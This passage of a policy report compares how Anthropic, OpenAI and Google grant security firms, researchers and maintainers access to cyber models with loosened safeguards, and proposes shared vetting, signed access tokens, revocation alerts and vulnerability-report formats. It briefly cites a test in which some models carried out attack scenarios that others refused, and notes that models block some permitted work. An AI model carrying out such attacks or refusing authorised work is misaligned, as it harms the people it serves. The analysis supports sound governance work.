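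OpenAI puts vulnerability triage under Blue, which gives fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol. If the firm also has Red approval, its Blue users get fewer refusals on the stronger GPT-6 Astra. To prove a flaw with a working exploit, a tester has to select Red, because OpenAI assigned exploit validation to that tier in August. OpenAI handles zero data retention separately from Daybreak approval, so the firm should confirm that its contract includes it for the models it plans to use.

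The firm can start with Google's CodeMender without joining Fairwind. The tool uses the general model Gemini 3.8 Flash by default, even for Fairwind members. Members can instead choose Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber or the cyber versions of Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon. Google Cloud recommends a cyber model for verifying flaws.

CodeMender's seven-day retention period is a problem for this firm. The firm can delete each session as soon as a scan finishes, but that is weaker protection than never storing the data. It would therefore need to check whether its zero-retention contract covers CodeMender.

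### Writing an exploit for a client

The firm needs Red Team Access to develop exploits under Anthropic's programme, and its CREST accreditation is enough to meet the professional evidence requirement. It also needs approval for client work, usually as a managed service, and can apply for this once it has any tier. Since Anthropic gives qualified applicants Defense Access while it considers them for Red Team Access, the one-week service review could overlap with the two-week tier review. Anthropic does not say whether it would review a service that depends on a tier the firm does not yet have.

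In a managed service, the firm may give the client only finished work that its staff have reviewed. But a penetration-test report often includes the exploit so that the client's developers can reproduce the flaw. An exploit written by Claude would probably count as finished work if a tester checked it, edited it and explained it in the report. Copying it into the report unread would not meet the rule.

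Data retention is the bigger obstacle because Anthropic's exemption covers only internal use. The firm would have to let Anthropic store prompts that may contain the client's code. The firm could ask the client to agree, wait for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, or do this job without the programme. CREST accreditation and a good security record do not help with this.

OpenAI requires the Red tier for the exploit. Every Red organisation may use GPT-5.6-Cyber, and GPT-6.2 Astra also refuses fewer requests at this tier. GPT-6 Cyber needs a further approval. It is less clear whether Red covers work for a client. OpenAI describes Daybreak as "intended for approved internal use only" and bars it from customer-facing workflows, but it also allows approved users to test systems they do not own if they have explicit authorisation.

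These rules are consistent if "internal" refers to the people operating the model rather than to the system under test. The participant addendum supports this reading because it allows a customer's own personnel to do authorised security work, including real-world testing. On this reading, the firm's testers could use Red to write the exploit as long as the client never used the model.

The managed services in OpenAI's partner programme, however, cover almost the same work. The programme's announcement, carried by the trade publication Pipeline, lists penetration testing among the services partners can provide. In this context, OpenAI describes Red as suited to "more specialized, closely governed work", as quoted by Cyber Daily.

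If ordinary Red approval already covered tests for clients, a testing firm would have less reason to become a partner, though partners also get engineering support from OpenAI and can build the models into products. The firm should get a written answer on whether Red approval covers client tests before it starts any, because using approved credentials in breach of the addendum could leave it with uncapped liability for a third party's claim.

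To use GPT-6 Cyber, the firm would also have to set up Private Safety Processing for its zero-retention project and route its API requests through an approved network address.

Google lets only internal security teams use its cyber models and does not say whether they may test clients' systems. The firm's 90 testers are an internal penetration-testing team, but most of the systems they test belong to other companies. In the launch announcement, Flynn includes "cybersecurity partners" among the programme's users, which suggests that security firms can join. The firm would also be selling tests rather than access to a model. These are reasons to expect Google to allow the work, but the firm would still need written permission.

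CodeMender would help only if the client supplied the web application's source code and agreed to let Google process excerpts of it. To test the live site without the code, the firm would need to build its own tool around one of Google's cyber models.

Some evidence suggests that Google's cyber models suit penetration testing. Google reports that its cloud security business, Wiz, tested Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber on an internal penetration-testing benchmark. The model's recall, the share of known problems it found, was 7.5–9.7% higher than that of leading rivals, at a cost 2.3 to 5.2 times lower. Because a Google business ran the test and the benchmark is private, a firm should run its own trial before choosing a model on this basis.

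### Testing the grid operator

For the grid job, the firm includes the client's written permission in its application to Anthropic for Specialized Access. The firm also has to list what Red Team Access doesn't let it do. The practical way to find out is to get Red Team Access first and record which authorised tasks Claude blocks.

The firm might still not qualify, because Anthropic intends the tier for organisations that focus on red teaming systemically important infrastructure, and this firm has one grid operator among many ordinary clients. The firm could strengthen its application by naming a specialist grid team. The operator cannot apply on the firm's behalf, because Anthropic expects outside testing firms to apply themselves.

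Anthropic does not define which parts of a company's network require Specialized Access, so it is unclear how much of the test needs it. The tier seems clearly intended for attacks on the computers that control substations. Red Team Access may be enough for the operator's public website, since it covers authorised penetration testing and operating critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify a company for Specialized Access. A billing system is harder to place because it doesn't control electricity but may connect to systems that do.

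Even with Specialized Access, the firm would need approval for client work and have to accept data retention. Anthropic limits constrained products to Defense Access but sets no similar limit on managed services, so client work under Specialized Access appears possible. The review with the US government has no target date, so promising the operator a test in a particular month would be risky.

OpenAI has no separate Daybreak tier for critical infrastructure. The grid test requires Red, as the web application exploit does, and raises the same question about client work.

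The firm might also be able to use OpenAI's Government Trusted Access for Cyber, which has extra terms set out in a participant addendum. It covers defensive work that supports an approved government mission, a government environment or "government-validated protected infrastructure", and security vendors may take part within that scope. A grid could qualify, but the addendum does not explain how a government validates infrastructure. The firm could not use this access for its web application client, because OpenAI excludes work outside the approved scope.

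Even a permitted test can be unsafe. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* reports that OpenAI recommends isolating cyber work from sensitive production systems and defining which systems and actions are authorised. The computers that run a power grid are highly sensitive production systems, so the firm would be wise to let the model work on a replica and have people decide which steps, if any, to try on the live system.

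Google also has no separate published level for testing infrastructure. It gives energy companies priority for Fairwind, so the grid operator may have a better chance of admission than the firm it hires. But the operator could not share its access with the firm, because Flynn limits use to employees on a member's internal teams. If the operator has such a team, that team could run the scans and give the firm the results to investigate.

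### Where the user limits apply

Anthropic's 75-user limit affects the firm as soon as it gets Red Team Access. The firm's three administrators take up seats, leaving 72 for its 90 testers, so 18 testers cannot use Claude to develop exploits. They can still use Defense Access for triage and validation.

Specialized Access is limited to 25 users, which leaves 22 places after the same three administrators. That is probably enough for one grid test, but not if the firm wants to give all its testers access or runs several large infrastructure tests at once.

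The two tiers together might cover everyone. If 20 testers had Specialized Access for grid work, the other 70 and the three administrators would need 73 Red Team seats. This works only if Anthropic counts the two tiers separately, which it does not confirm, and if the firm passes the government review.

The firm could also rotate access among its testers. Administrators can add people without a new application, but only from the team named in the original one. Anthropic does not say whether a firm may name 90 people and give 72 of them access at a time, or whether a second Claude organisation with its own application would get another 75 seats. The firm should ask Anthropic before planning around either option.

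OpenAI and Google have published no user limits, but they may still have them. A reviewer could approve a smaller team than the firm wants.

### What the firm can reuse

The firm would need much the same paperwork and security for all three programmes. The table lists six documents, followed by six controls.

| Document or control | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant's government ID | Required | Required | Unpublished |
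| Company details | Required | Required | Unpublished |
| Description of security work | Required | May be required | Unpublished |
| CREST accreditation | Accepted | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Client's permission for the test | Proof required for the grid job | Permission required | Permission required |
| Description of the client service | Required | Likely for partners | Unpublished |
| Phishing-resistant login | Required | Required | Required |
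| Accounts for individual staff | Required | Required | Required |
| Access limited to relevant staff | Required | Required | Required |
| Background checks on staff | Required | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Company-controlled devices | Required | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Network restrictions | Required | Required for GPT-6 Cyber API requests | Unpublished |

Five of the six documents have a known or likely use in at least two programmes. Only Anthropic has said it accepts the sixth, the CREST accreditation, although the firm could offer it to the others. Three of the six controls apply in all three programmes. The network restrictions overlap less than they appear to in the table, because Anthropic wants limits on outgoing connections while OpenAI checks where a request comes from.

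Anthropic lets applicants download their application as a PDF, so the firm could also save some writing by reusing its answers for OpenAI and Google. It would still have to adapt the description of its work to each developer's tiers.

The firm has to repeat five steps with each developer: set up the right account, apply, go through the developer's checks, accept its terms and configure access. That makes 15 steps for the three programmes, not counting Anthropic's approval for client work, its separate review for Specialized Access, OpenAI's approval for GPT-6 Cyber or a possible application to become an OpenAI partner. The firm can prepare faster by reusing documents, but it still has to wait for each developer's decision.

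### Why no two tiers match

The tiers look similar from their names, but the same job can fall at different levels.

| Task | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review code and patch known flaws | No approval needed | No approval needed | No approval needed |
| Analyse malware | Defense Access | Blue | Fairwind |
| Prove a flaw with a working exploit | Defense Access, if it counts as validation | Red | General models may refuse; Fairwind for cyber models |
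| Develop exploits for a penetration test | Red Team Access | Red | Fairwind, if it counts as authorised threat simulation |
| Test a power grid's control systems | Specialized Access | Red | Fairwind, with no separate level |

Defense Access and Blue are the most similar programmes. Both cover malware analysis and incident response, and both are open to individuals. They differ on using an exploit to prove that a flaw is real. Anthropic can treat this as validation under Defense Access, but OpenAI assigns it to Red. Defense Access also provides Mythos 5.2 with adjusted safeguards, while Blue provides GPT-6.2 Astra with the standard safeguards.

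Anthropic's Red Team Access and OpenAI's Red both cover penetration testing, but OpenAI has no equivalent of Anthropic's higher tier for high-risk infrastructure tests. Red therefore covers work that Anthropic divides among Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. Google's single Fairwind membership covers malware analysis, reverse engineering and threat simulation, so it does not match any one tier at the other two companies.

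These differences would matter if one developer relied on another's approval. If Anthropic treated Blue as equal to Defense Access, it would let a customer whom OpenAI had approved only for less risky work validate exploits. If it treated Red as equal to Specialized Access, it would skip the government review it requires for its own applicants.

### Independent researchers

An independent researcher has fewer options than the firm, but applying to Anthropic is simpler. The researcher can apply for Defense Access with a photo ID and a description of their work. Anthropic counts bug bounty research and coordinated disclosure as internal use, provided the researcher follows the bounty programme's rules and isn't working for a client. The researcher therefore doesn't need a second approval to investigate and report a flaw in someone else's software.

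Approval changes the safeguards, but access can still be expensive or limited. On a Pro plan, the researcher has to buy usage credits to use Mythos. On the Max and Ultra plans, Mythos and Fable together can use up to half of the weekly allowance, after which the researcher must buy credits or switch models.

Red Team Access is closed to individuals, but a one-person company might qualify. Anthropic accepts a recent CVE credit in a testing firm's own name as sufficient professional evidence and sets no minimum staff size for firms that use this route. A researcher could register a company, publish a finding under its name and apply from a Console or Enterprise account. The company would also have to meet the security requirements, and Anthropic could still refuse it.

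Under OpenAI's programme, the researcher can apply only for Blue and needs a hardware security key. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol but does not cover exploit validation. A researcher who needs a working exploit to convince a sceptical maintainer may therefore get help from Claude, but OpenAI's tier rules don't allow them to get it from a model with reduced safeguards. The firm's testers can avoid this limit by switching from Blue to Red.

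Google does not appear to offer individuals a way into Fairwind. The researcher can still run CodeMender as an ordinary Google Cloud customer, but the general models may refuse to verify a flaw.

### Open-source maintainers

A maintainer often needs less access than a penetration tester. Maintainers can review their project's code and fix known flaws without special approval from any of the three developers. Someone who reports a flaw may also supply the exploit, so the maintainer only has to understand it and write the patch.

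A maintainer who needs looser safeguards can apply to Anthropic for Defense Access as an individual, but the approval doesn't cover anyone else on the project. A non-profit behind a larger project can apply as an organisation and give access to several people.

OpenAI's Blue tier is open to maintainers on the same terms as other individuals. The DropTimes' *OpenAI Includes Open-Source Maintainers in $1 Billion Daybreak Access Commitment* reports that maintainers can also register interest in subsidised Daybreak access. OpenAI is giving priority at first to American organisations with limited security resources. It has not defined which independent projects qualify, so a volunteer in Brazil who maintains a widely used library cannot tell whether to expect a subsidy.

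OpenAI also supports projects through Patch the Planet, which it founded with the security firm Trail of Bits to help maintainers turn findings into fixes. By June more than 30 projects had agreed to take part, including curl and the programming languages Python and Go, according to ITPro. This support may help an overworked maintainer more than a model that refuses fewer requests, because projects often lack people to check and fix bugs.

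Google's position on software maintainers is more ambiguous. Google named them among the groups with priority for Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, but Fairwind accepts applications from organisations through their Google Cloud account teams. A foundation that supports a large project could apply that way, but a volunteer who maintains a small library alone has no evident way to apply, even if thousands of companies use it.

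## What the programmes could share, from evidence to vulnerability reports

No published standard lets one AI developer reuse another's vetting of a security firm. Six bodies could plausibly write one: the Frontier Model Forum, NIST, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, an industry group), FIRST and CREST. As of 5 December 2026, none appears to have published one or announced a pilot.

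The obvious place to start is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose six members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to its *AI-Cyber Workstream* page, the Forum's cyber work aims at shared threat models, safety evaluations and risk thresholds. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) discusses when a model becomes dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. This work is mainly about models, whereas an access programme also has to judge people. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) could eventually lead to formal standards, but it concentrates on how developers build their systems.

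*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a RUSI study (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), found that as of May even the outside evaluators who test models for dangerous abilities had no shared international standard for access. Developers decided case by case, and their agreements used different words for levels of access.

The three companies are at least willing to appear together, as all of them signed OpenAI's open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. Accepting a rival's judgement of a customer would be a much bigger commitment than signing a letter.

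### Evidence

Evidence is the easiest layer to share because a firm applying for access already holds its certificates and can send the same files to all three developers.

| Credential | What it shows | What a developer still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | An auditor found that the organisation manages information security systematically | Which offices, systems and services the certificate covers |
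| SOC 2 Type II report | An accountant tested whether security controls worked over a period of months | Which controls, and whether any failed |
| CREST accreditation | CREST assessed the firm's services | Which kinds of testing it covers |
| FIRST membership | Existing members sponsored the organisation's incident response team | Whether the organisation also does offensive testing |

An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate is decent evidence that a firm can protect a client's code, but it does not show that anyone there can test a network. CREST accreditation is more useful for judging testing ability. DNV, an accredited company, says in *We are CREST accredited* that CREST audits a firm's operating procedures, testing approaches and security measures.

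CREST has also moved closer to what the AI developers want to know by adding, in July 2026, an optional module that recognises responsible use of AI in penetration testing. Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* lists the first ten firms to earn it. Ten firms are far too few for a developer to make the module compulsory, but it would be a sensible addition to a list of accepted proofs. A separate CREST standard from August, described in *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* (Tarre, 2026), is for companies that test their clients' AI systems, so it is weaker evidence that a company can be trusted with a model that writes exploits.

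A common standard for evidence could be short. For each credential, it would specify the holder's legal name and registration number, the issuer, the scope, the dates, and a place to check that the credential is still valid. Anthropic already tells applicants that the name on their evidence must match the organisation it is verifying. This matters in large corporate groups, where the parent company may hold the certificate while a subsidiary applies.

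The main legal obstacle is confidentiality. A SOC 2 report describes a company's defences in detail, so companies usually show it only to people who have signed a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic could not simply forward a customer's report to Google, but the customer could send it to both.

The developers would probably help applicants more by agreeing on a list of existing credentials than by inventing a new certificate for AI access. NSTAC's *Strategy for Increasing Trust* (2023), from a committee that advises the US president on security and telecommunications, found that the growing number of security requirements and assurance programmes was diverting resources.

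### Identity

Most large companies already have the technology to log in to several developers' services with one identity. In a federated login, an employee signs in to the company's own system, which sends the outside service a signed message confirming who the employee is. Workload identity does the same for a program.

These systems prove that a company vouches for a person or program, but not that the company behind an Anthropic account is the one OpenAI has already checked. One possible common identifier for companies is the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that banks and regulators use to identify the parties to financial transactions.

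A signed digital credential could link that identifier to a checked fact. Suppose CREST issued one to a testing firm:

1. CREST checks the firm and creates a file containing its identifier, its accreditation, an expiry date and the firm's public key, a number that others can use to check the firm's digital signature.
2. CREST signs the file and sends it to the firm, which keeps it in a digital wallet.
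3. The firm applies to OpenAI and sends the file. OpenAI replies with a random number, and the firm signs it with a private key that only the firm holds. Someone who had merely copied the file could not do this.
4. OpenAI uses CREST's own public key to check that CREST signed the file and that nobody has altered it.
5. OpenAI checks the expiry date and downloads CREST's status list to see whether the accreditation is still valid.

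To revoke the credential, CREST changes the firm's entry on the status list. Under a World Wide Web Consortium standard, such a list has at least 131,072 entries and the checker downloads the whole list, so CREST cannot tell which firm OpenAI is considering.

For individuals, the credential could show that an accredited service had checked a passport and a selfie, without including either image. This would protect privacy better than sending a passport to three companies. The standard would have to specify how thorough the check was, and NIST's digital identity guidelines already define three assurance levels for this.

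The harder part is agreeing whose signature to trust. Leslie Beavers, then acting chief information officer of the US Defense Department, made a similar point to DefenseScoop about linking the login systems of allied militaries: "the more challenging part is the cooperation portion". Three American companies have an easier job than several armed forces, but they would still have to agree on which issuers to trust and what happens when an issuer makes a mistake.

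### The vetting decision

None of the programmes currently recognises another's approvals. To rely on another developer's approval, a developer would need a record of which organisation had been approved, for what tasks, on what evidence, under what conditions and until when.

OpenAI's rules suggest that the developers are far from accepting each other's approvals. A customer with Daybreak Red approval still needs a separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's strongest cyber model. If OpenAI does not accept its own earlier approval for that model, it is unlikely to accept one from Anthropic. The developers also judge applicants by different policies, and better paperwork will not remove those differences.

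A more realistic option is to share the results of completed checks, but not the decision on whether to admit the firm. With the firm's permission, Anthropic could issue a signed statement that on a certain date it confirmed the firm's registration, its administrator's identity and its CREST accreditation. OpenAI could then skip those checks and still refuse the firm. This would save less time than full recognition, because the judgement is probably the slow part of a difficult application, but each developer would still decide who can use its models.

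Published criteria would help too. Four Comcast employees, writing for Aspen Digital, propose a framework called Responsible Advanced Access. It would set public rules on who is eligible, what participants must do, in what order they get access, who coordinates the process, and how the rules are enforced. They compare it to coordinated disclosure, which came after a period when researchers published flaws without warning and companies treated them as attackers.

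The comparison suggests that the programmes could reach a common standard, but that it could take many years. The first computer emergency response team was set up at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988, and the international standard on vulnerability disclosure was published in 2014. The proposal also gives priority to organisations whose disruption would harm the country, which would suit Comcast, a large communications company, better than a small testing firm.

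### A common list of tasks

Names such as "Red" and "Defense Access" cover different work in different programmes, and the developers change what the names cover. A shared vocabulary should therefore describe tasks. Each developer could keep its own tiers and publish which tasks each tier allows.

Hurel and colleagues recommend something similar for evaluators, with three levels of access to a model. At the lowest level, an evaluator can only send queries and read the answers. At the highest, the evaluator can inspect the model's internal workings and documents about its development. A vocabulary for security customers has to describe what they may do with a model, whereas these levels describe how much of it someone can see.

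An entry might look like this:

| Field | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Validate a suspected flaw, version 1.0 |
| Permitted work | Write and run code that triggers one identified flaw |
| Where to stop | Once the test proves the flaw; no taking data, keeping access or moving to other machines |
| Target | A copy of the software in an isolated environment |
| Authority | The user's organisation owns the software, its owner has agreed in writing, or its licence or bug bounty rules allow the test |
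| Who may receive the exploit | The user's security team and the software's owner or maintainer |
| Permission today | Anthropic: Defense Access. OpenAI: Red. Google: Fairwind for cyber models |

Running the same code against a client's live website would be a separate task with its own entry, as would turning a crash into full control of a machine. Listing these tasks separately would clear up much of the confusion about the boundary between validation and exploit development.

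The developers could build a shared vocabulary on existing work. NIST's NICE framework lists tasks and skills for cybersecurity jobs, and MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue lists techniques that attackers use. ATT&CK is less suitable as a list of permissions, because a criminal and a hired red team use the same techniques. The vocabulary also has to include the owner's consent and the point at which the work must stop.

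An agreed definition would not make the models behave alike, because OpenAI and Anthropic both still block some permitted work. The developers could measure the difference by running the same set of sample requests for each task and publishing how many each model completes. This would be much like a public version of OpenAI's internal completion test.

### The runtime signal

OpenAI's `daybreak_red` setting depends on OpenAI's own approval records, so it would not work with another provider. If a customer sent the same value to Anthropic, Anthropic would have no approval to look up and no safeguards called Red to apply.

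A portable signal would have to include proof that it is genuine. It could be a short signed message, or token, that specifies the issuer, the firm it is for, the developer that may accept it, the permitted task, the target and the expiry time. The OAuth family of standards, which websites use to grant limited access to accounts, already includes a format for listing permitted actions and locations. Each developer would still have to write rules to translate a permitted task, such as "validate a suspected flaw", into settings for its own classifiers.

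Naming the target in the token could breach a testing firm's promise not to reveal its clients. The token could carry a reference number instead, and the firm could keep the client's signed permission for an audit. This would protect the client's identity, but the developer itself could no longer check the scope.

The expiry time is also hard to choose. A token that lasts an hour is safer if someone steals it, but GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to compromise the AI Security Institute's hardest range, so a long job would have to renew its token many times. Each renewal would, however, be a chance to stop a customer who has lost approval.

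The same token could also lead to different behaviour in different models. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a system for AI agents that work across organisations. Each organisation issues certificates to its agents, and the system checks that an agent is running the approved model, tools and instructions. In tests of 14 attack scenarios on five models, some models refused attacks that others carried out. Fixed checks outside the model stopped the attacks they targeted in nearly all trials.

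The test supports putting the scope limits in software the testing firm controls, such as a network filter that blocks every address outside the client's list, although it covered only fourteen scenarios and was not about penetration testing. The firm could use the same filter with Claude, GPT and Gemini. The Open Secure AI Alliance is a Linux Foundation project that shares defensive models and tools. Its *AI security has to be built in the open* argues for portable defences in general because they keep working when the model or the supplier changes.

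### Monitoring

Developers already exchange some warnings. According to the *FMF Information Sharing* page, members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks, as well as threats and capabilities of concern. The threats include attempts to get unauthorised access to a model, so the agreement could cover a stolen account. It less obviously covers an approved firm that breaks its contract.

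OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) gives a good reason to go further. It warns that attackers already spread their activity across several models, accounts and platforms. A developer that sees only part of an operation may find nothing alarming in it. OpenAI wanted faster sharing of abuse patterns and attackers' tactics through the Forum or a similar body.

Formats for this already exist. STIX is a common language for describing threats, and FIRST's Traffic Light Protocol uses colours to show how far a recipient may pass information on. The developers would still need a standard way to state how certain a warning is and whether a person has reviewed it. A red team's normal work looks like an attack, so if Anthropic sent OpenAI every automated flag, honest testers would get a bad reputation.

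Confidentiality limits what a developer can send. A flagged prompt may include a client's source code or an unfixed flaw, so the warning should describe the pattern and leave out the prompt. Sometimes the developer will have little to send, as under Anthropic's planned Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, where flags go to the customer.

Competition and export law create more uncertainty. Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told Congress that effective sharing depends on clear guidance about what these laws allow (*The AI Security Landscape*, 2026). Meserole represents the companies that would benefit from such guidance, but the request is reasonable, because a company's lawyers will be more willing to approve an urgent warning if they know in advance that it is legal.

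### Revocation

Each developer can already remove its own users. OpenAI also lists several milder responses, including lowering usage limits, requiring a fresh login and moving the user to a lower tier. No developer has published a rule for telling the others when it takes such action.

The technology is fairly mature. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains the OpenID Connect login standard, also has standards for sending security alerts between services. A provider can use one type of alert to report that it has disabled an account, and can give hijacking as the reason. Google already sends these alerts to apps that let people sign in with a Google account.

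Deciding who may tell whom is harder, and the answer should depend on why access ended:

| Why access ended | What other developers could receive |
|---|---|
| Someone stole the account | An immediate alert with technical signs of the theft |
| A certificate expired | Nothing from the developer; the issuer's status list shows the expiry |
| The customer broke the rules | The firm's identifier, the date and the type of violation, after the firm has had a chance to reply |
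| A government ordered it | Whatever the order allows |
| The customer left | Nothing |

In an emergency, a developer could report a testing firm's suspected violation before hearing from the firm, but it should label the report as unconfirmed, tell the firm what it sent, and correct any mistake with every recipient. Otherwise, the firm could lose access to all its tools within hours because of one developer's false alarm.

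Privacy law makes it easier to share information about companies than about people. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects the name and record of an individual tester, but not data about a company as such. It recognises network security as a legitimate reason to use personal data. It is stricter about data on criminal offences, and an accusation that a named researcher broke into a system might count as such data. The safest common rule would be to share the firm's status by default and identify an individual only when the other programmes need the name to prevent harm.

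The other developers should also make their own decisions after receiving an alert. If three competitors agreed to exclude a security vendor, the vendor could accuse them of an illegal boycott.

Some access should end even if no one has reported misuse. Hurel and colleagues warn about accounts that stay open after an evaluator's work is finished, and recommend credentials that expire automatically. A testing firm's permission for one client could likewise expire on the last day of the contract.

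### Vulnerability reports

Programmes can exchange findings without agreeing on who deserves access, and several common formats already exist:

| Format | What it does | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| CVE | Gives a publicly disclosed flaw a number that everyone can use | Says little about flaws that nobody has disclosed |
| CSAF | Lets software makers publish advisories that other programs can read, including which products are affected | Usually comes after the maker has investigated |
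| OSV | Links a flaw to exact versions of open-source packages | Does not suit private, in-house software |

OpenSSF hosts the OSV format, so one of the six bodies already maintains part of what the developers need. But all three formats mainly help people responding to a known flaw. A maintainer who receives a private report from an AI model needs other information: where the flaw is, how to reproduce it, which model found it, how severe it seems, when the finder plans to publish, and whether a person has checked it.

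Kovacs reports that Anthropic's OSS Scanner sends unreviewed, model-generated reports to open-source projects that opt in. Maintainers who opt in may still want to read reviewed reports first. A standard field showing whether a report has been reviewed would let their software sort reports automatically, whichever AI developer they came from.

Finding duplicates across developers is harder than agreeing on a format. Two models may find the same bug through different inputs, so the comparison has to use the faulty code's location and the underlying cause. Hashing the locations before exchanging them might not keep them secret, because an outsider who obtained a hash could hash every function in a popular library and look for a match. A trusted coordinator that can see the reports would be safer, and Gold Eagle's reporting tool is one attempt at this.

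### Reforming the CVE system

The CVE system matters because almost every other tool uses its numbers. It was under strain before the restricted models arrived. MITRE, the non-profit that runs it, relies on a US government contract that came within a day of expiring in April 2025. NIST's National Vulnerability Database, which adds severity scores and lists of affected products to CVE entries, fell far behind in 2024.

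The volume could now grow much faster. The CVE programme published roughly 40,000 records in 2024, while some of Glasswing's partners reported 129,000 verified flaws in about four months. Many of those flaws will never need a CVE number, because they are in private systems or developers fixed them before release. But if even a quarter needed one, these partners alone would have added most of a normal year's records.

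In August, NIST asked for advice on modernising its vulnerability database. Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek responded with *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, which proposes four structural changes to rebuild the wider CVE system. They argue that AI-driven threats are outpacing traditional ways of managing vulnerabilities.

If the organisation that reports a flaw also supplied the affected versions and the type of weakness in a standard form, NIST would have less to add by hand. AI developers are well placed to do this, since their models have already analysed the code. Claude's severity ratings often differ from the maintainers', so the record should include both and show who gave each. Funding from several governments or companies would also make the system less dependent on one contract. These changes would help users learn sooner which patches to install, though they would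 not produce the patches themselves.

### GA4GH Passports

Human genetics researchers faced a similar problem. Hospitals and research bodies hold genetic data that could identify patients, and each has a committee that decides who may use it. A scientist who wanted several datasets had to prove the same things to each committee.

The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH), a standards body, approved its Passport standard in 2019. A researcher's Passport contains signed statements called visas. A visa might confirm that the researcher works at a certain university, has accepted a set of terms, or has a committee's permission to use a particular dataset. Each visa records who made the statement and when. The service that holds the data reads the visas and applies its own rules to decide whether to grant access.

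The US National Institutes of Health and ELIXIR, a European network for biological data, both adopted the standard. It probably lasted because it required little of the data holders, who shared identity, evidence and the format for recording a decision, but no committee had to accept another's judgement. Public funding also helped, because these institutions were not competing for customers.

A security version could work almost unchanged for the first two layers. CREST would issue one visa, an identity service would issue another, and a client could issue a third that authorised a test until a certain date. The client's visa would prove that the tester had permission, which accreditations do not.

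### The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement

The Common Criteria are an international standard for testing the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, member governments accept certificates issued in other member countries, so a manufacturer does not have to repeat the evaluation in each market. Five countries started the arrangement in 1998, and about 30 now take part.

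This is true mutual recognition, and it has lasted for more than 25 years. The members use the same criteria and evaluation method, and they inspect each other's certification bodies. Countries that do not issue certificates can still accept those issued by others. Members can make exceptions for national security.

The members once accepted each other's certificates up to the fourth of seven assurance levels. A 2014 revision lowered the general limit to the second level, except for products tested against detailed requirements the members had written together.

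This suggests that the AI developers should start by recognising each other's vetting for low-risk work such as malware analysis, and leave tests of power grids until last, if they include them at all. It also shows how much administration recognition needs, since Anthropic and OpenAI would have to let each other inspect their vetting teams. Manufacturers have long complained that Common Criteria evaluations are slow and expensive, and slowness would be a serious problem in a field where the models change every month.

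### Invidem

Banks have to check who their customers are and where their money comes from. In 2019 a group of large Nordic banks set up a joint company, later called Invidem, to do part of this work once on behalf of all of them. Its owners came to include Danske Bank, DNB, Handelsbanken, Nordea, SEB and Swedbank. A business would submit its information to Invidem, which would check it and pass it to the banks that needed it.

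The owners gave up on the project in 2022, probably because of problems that the access programmes also face. Each bank had its own view of risk and its own computer systems, and the rules differed between countries. Under EU law, a bank that relies on someone else's checks also remains responsible for the result, so a cautious bank had good reason to repeat the work and pay for it twice.

Invidem is the closest of the three precedents, because its owners were competitors checking commercial customers under legal pressure. Although it failed, competitors can still share some information. Swift, the bank messaging network, has run a document registry for banks since 2014, and it has thousands of members. Each bank uploads one set of standard documents about itself and chooses who may see them. The banks that read the documents make their own decisions.

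## Arguments for and against shared vetting

Swift's registry lets banks share documents while each bank decides for itself. Shared vetting of AI customers would go further and could take two forms. With shared checks, one body would confirm facts about an applicant, such as its registration, accreditation and security controls, and each developer would still decide whether to admit it. With a shared decision, one approval would admit the applicant to all three programmes. Most of the objections apply mainly to a shared decision.

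### Duplicated work

A testing firm that wants all three companies' models has to complete at least 15 steps and send much the same paperwork three times. The developers duplicate work too, since each pays people to confirm the same company registration. Anthropic's Red Team reviews are already late, and its reviewers could spend more time on difficult applicants if someone else checked the certificates.

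No developer has published how long its reviewers spend on each part of an application, so nobody outside the companies knows how much time shared vetting would save. If reviewers spend most of their time judging whether a firm's plans are acceptable, shared checks would barely shorten the queue.

### Small firms, researchers and maintainers

Small firms have the most trouble meeting three sets of rules, so one public list of accepted evidence would help them more than it would help a large bank. It would also help organisations that never apply directly. TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* describes a plan to reach small infrastructure operators through trusted intermediaries, such as security vendors and industry bodies. Under shared vetting, an intermediary could vouch for a water utility once instead of three times.

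A shared decision could also hurt small applicants. Today a firm that one developer wrongly refuses can try the other two, which it couldn't do if all three shared a decision. If the shared standard required an expensive accreditation, it would favour firms that already have one, whereas Anthropic's current rules give young firms another way to qualify.

The main obstacle for independent researchers is that Anthropic and OpenAI don't accept individuals for offensive work, however well they prove their identity. A shared identity check wouldn't change that policy.

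Maintainers mostly lack time and money. In August, Anthropic set up a Defender Advantage Fund with $35 million in credits for organisations that patch open-source software or automate parts of that work. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, the form for its subsidies, warns that applying guarantees neither funding nor access. Neither scheme depends on shared vetting, and both probably help a volunteer maintainer more than approval for a second programme would.

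### Published criteria and appeals

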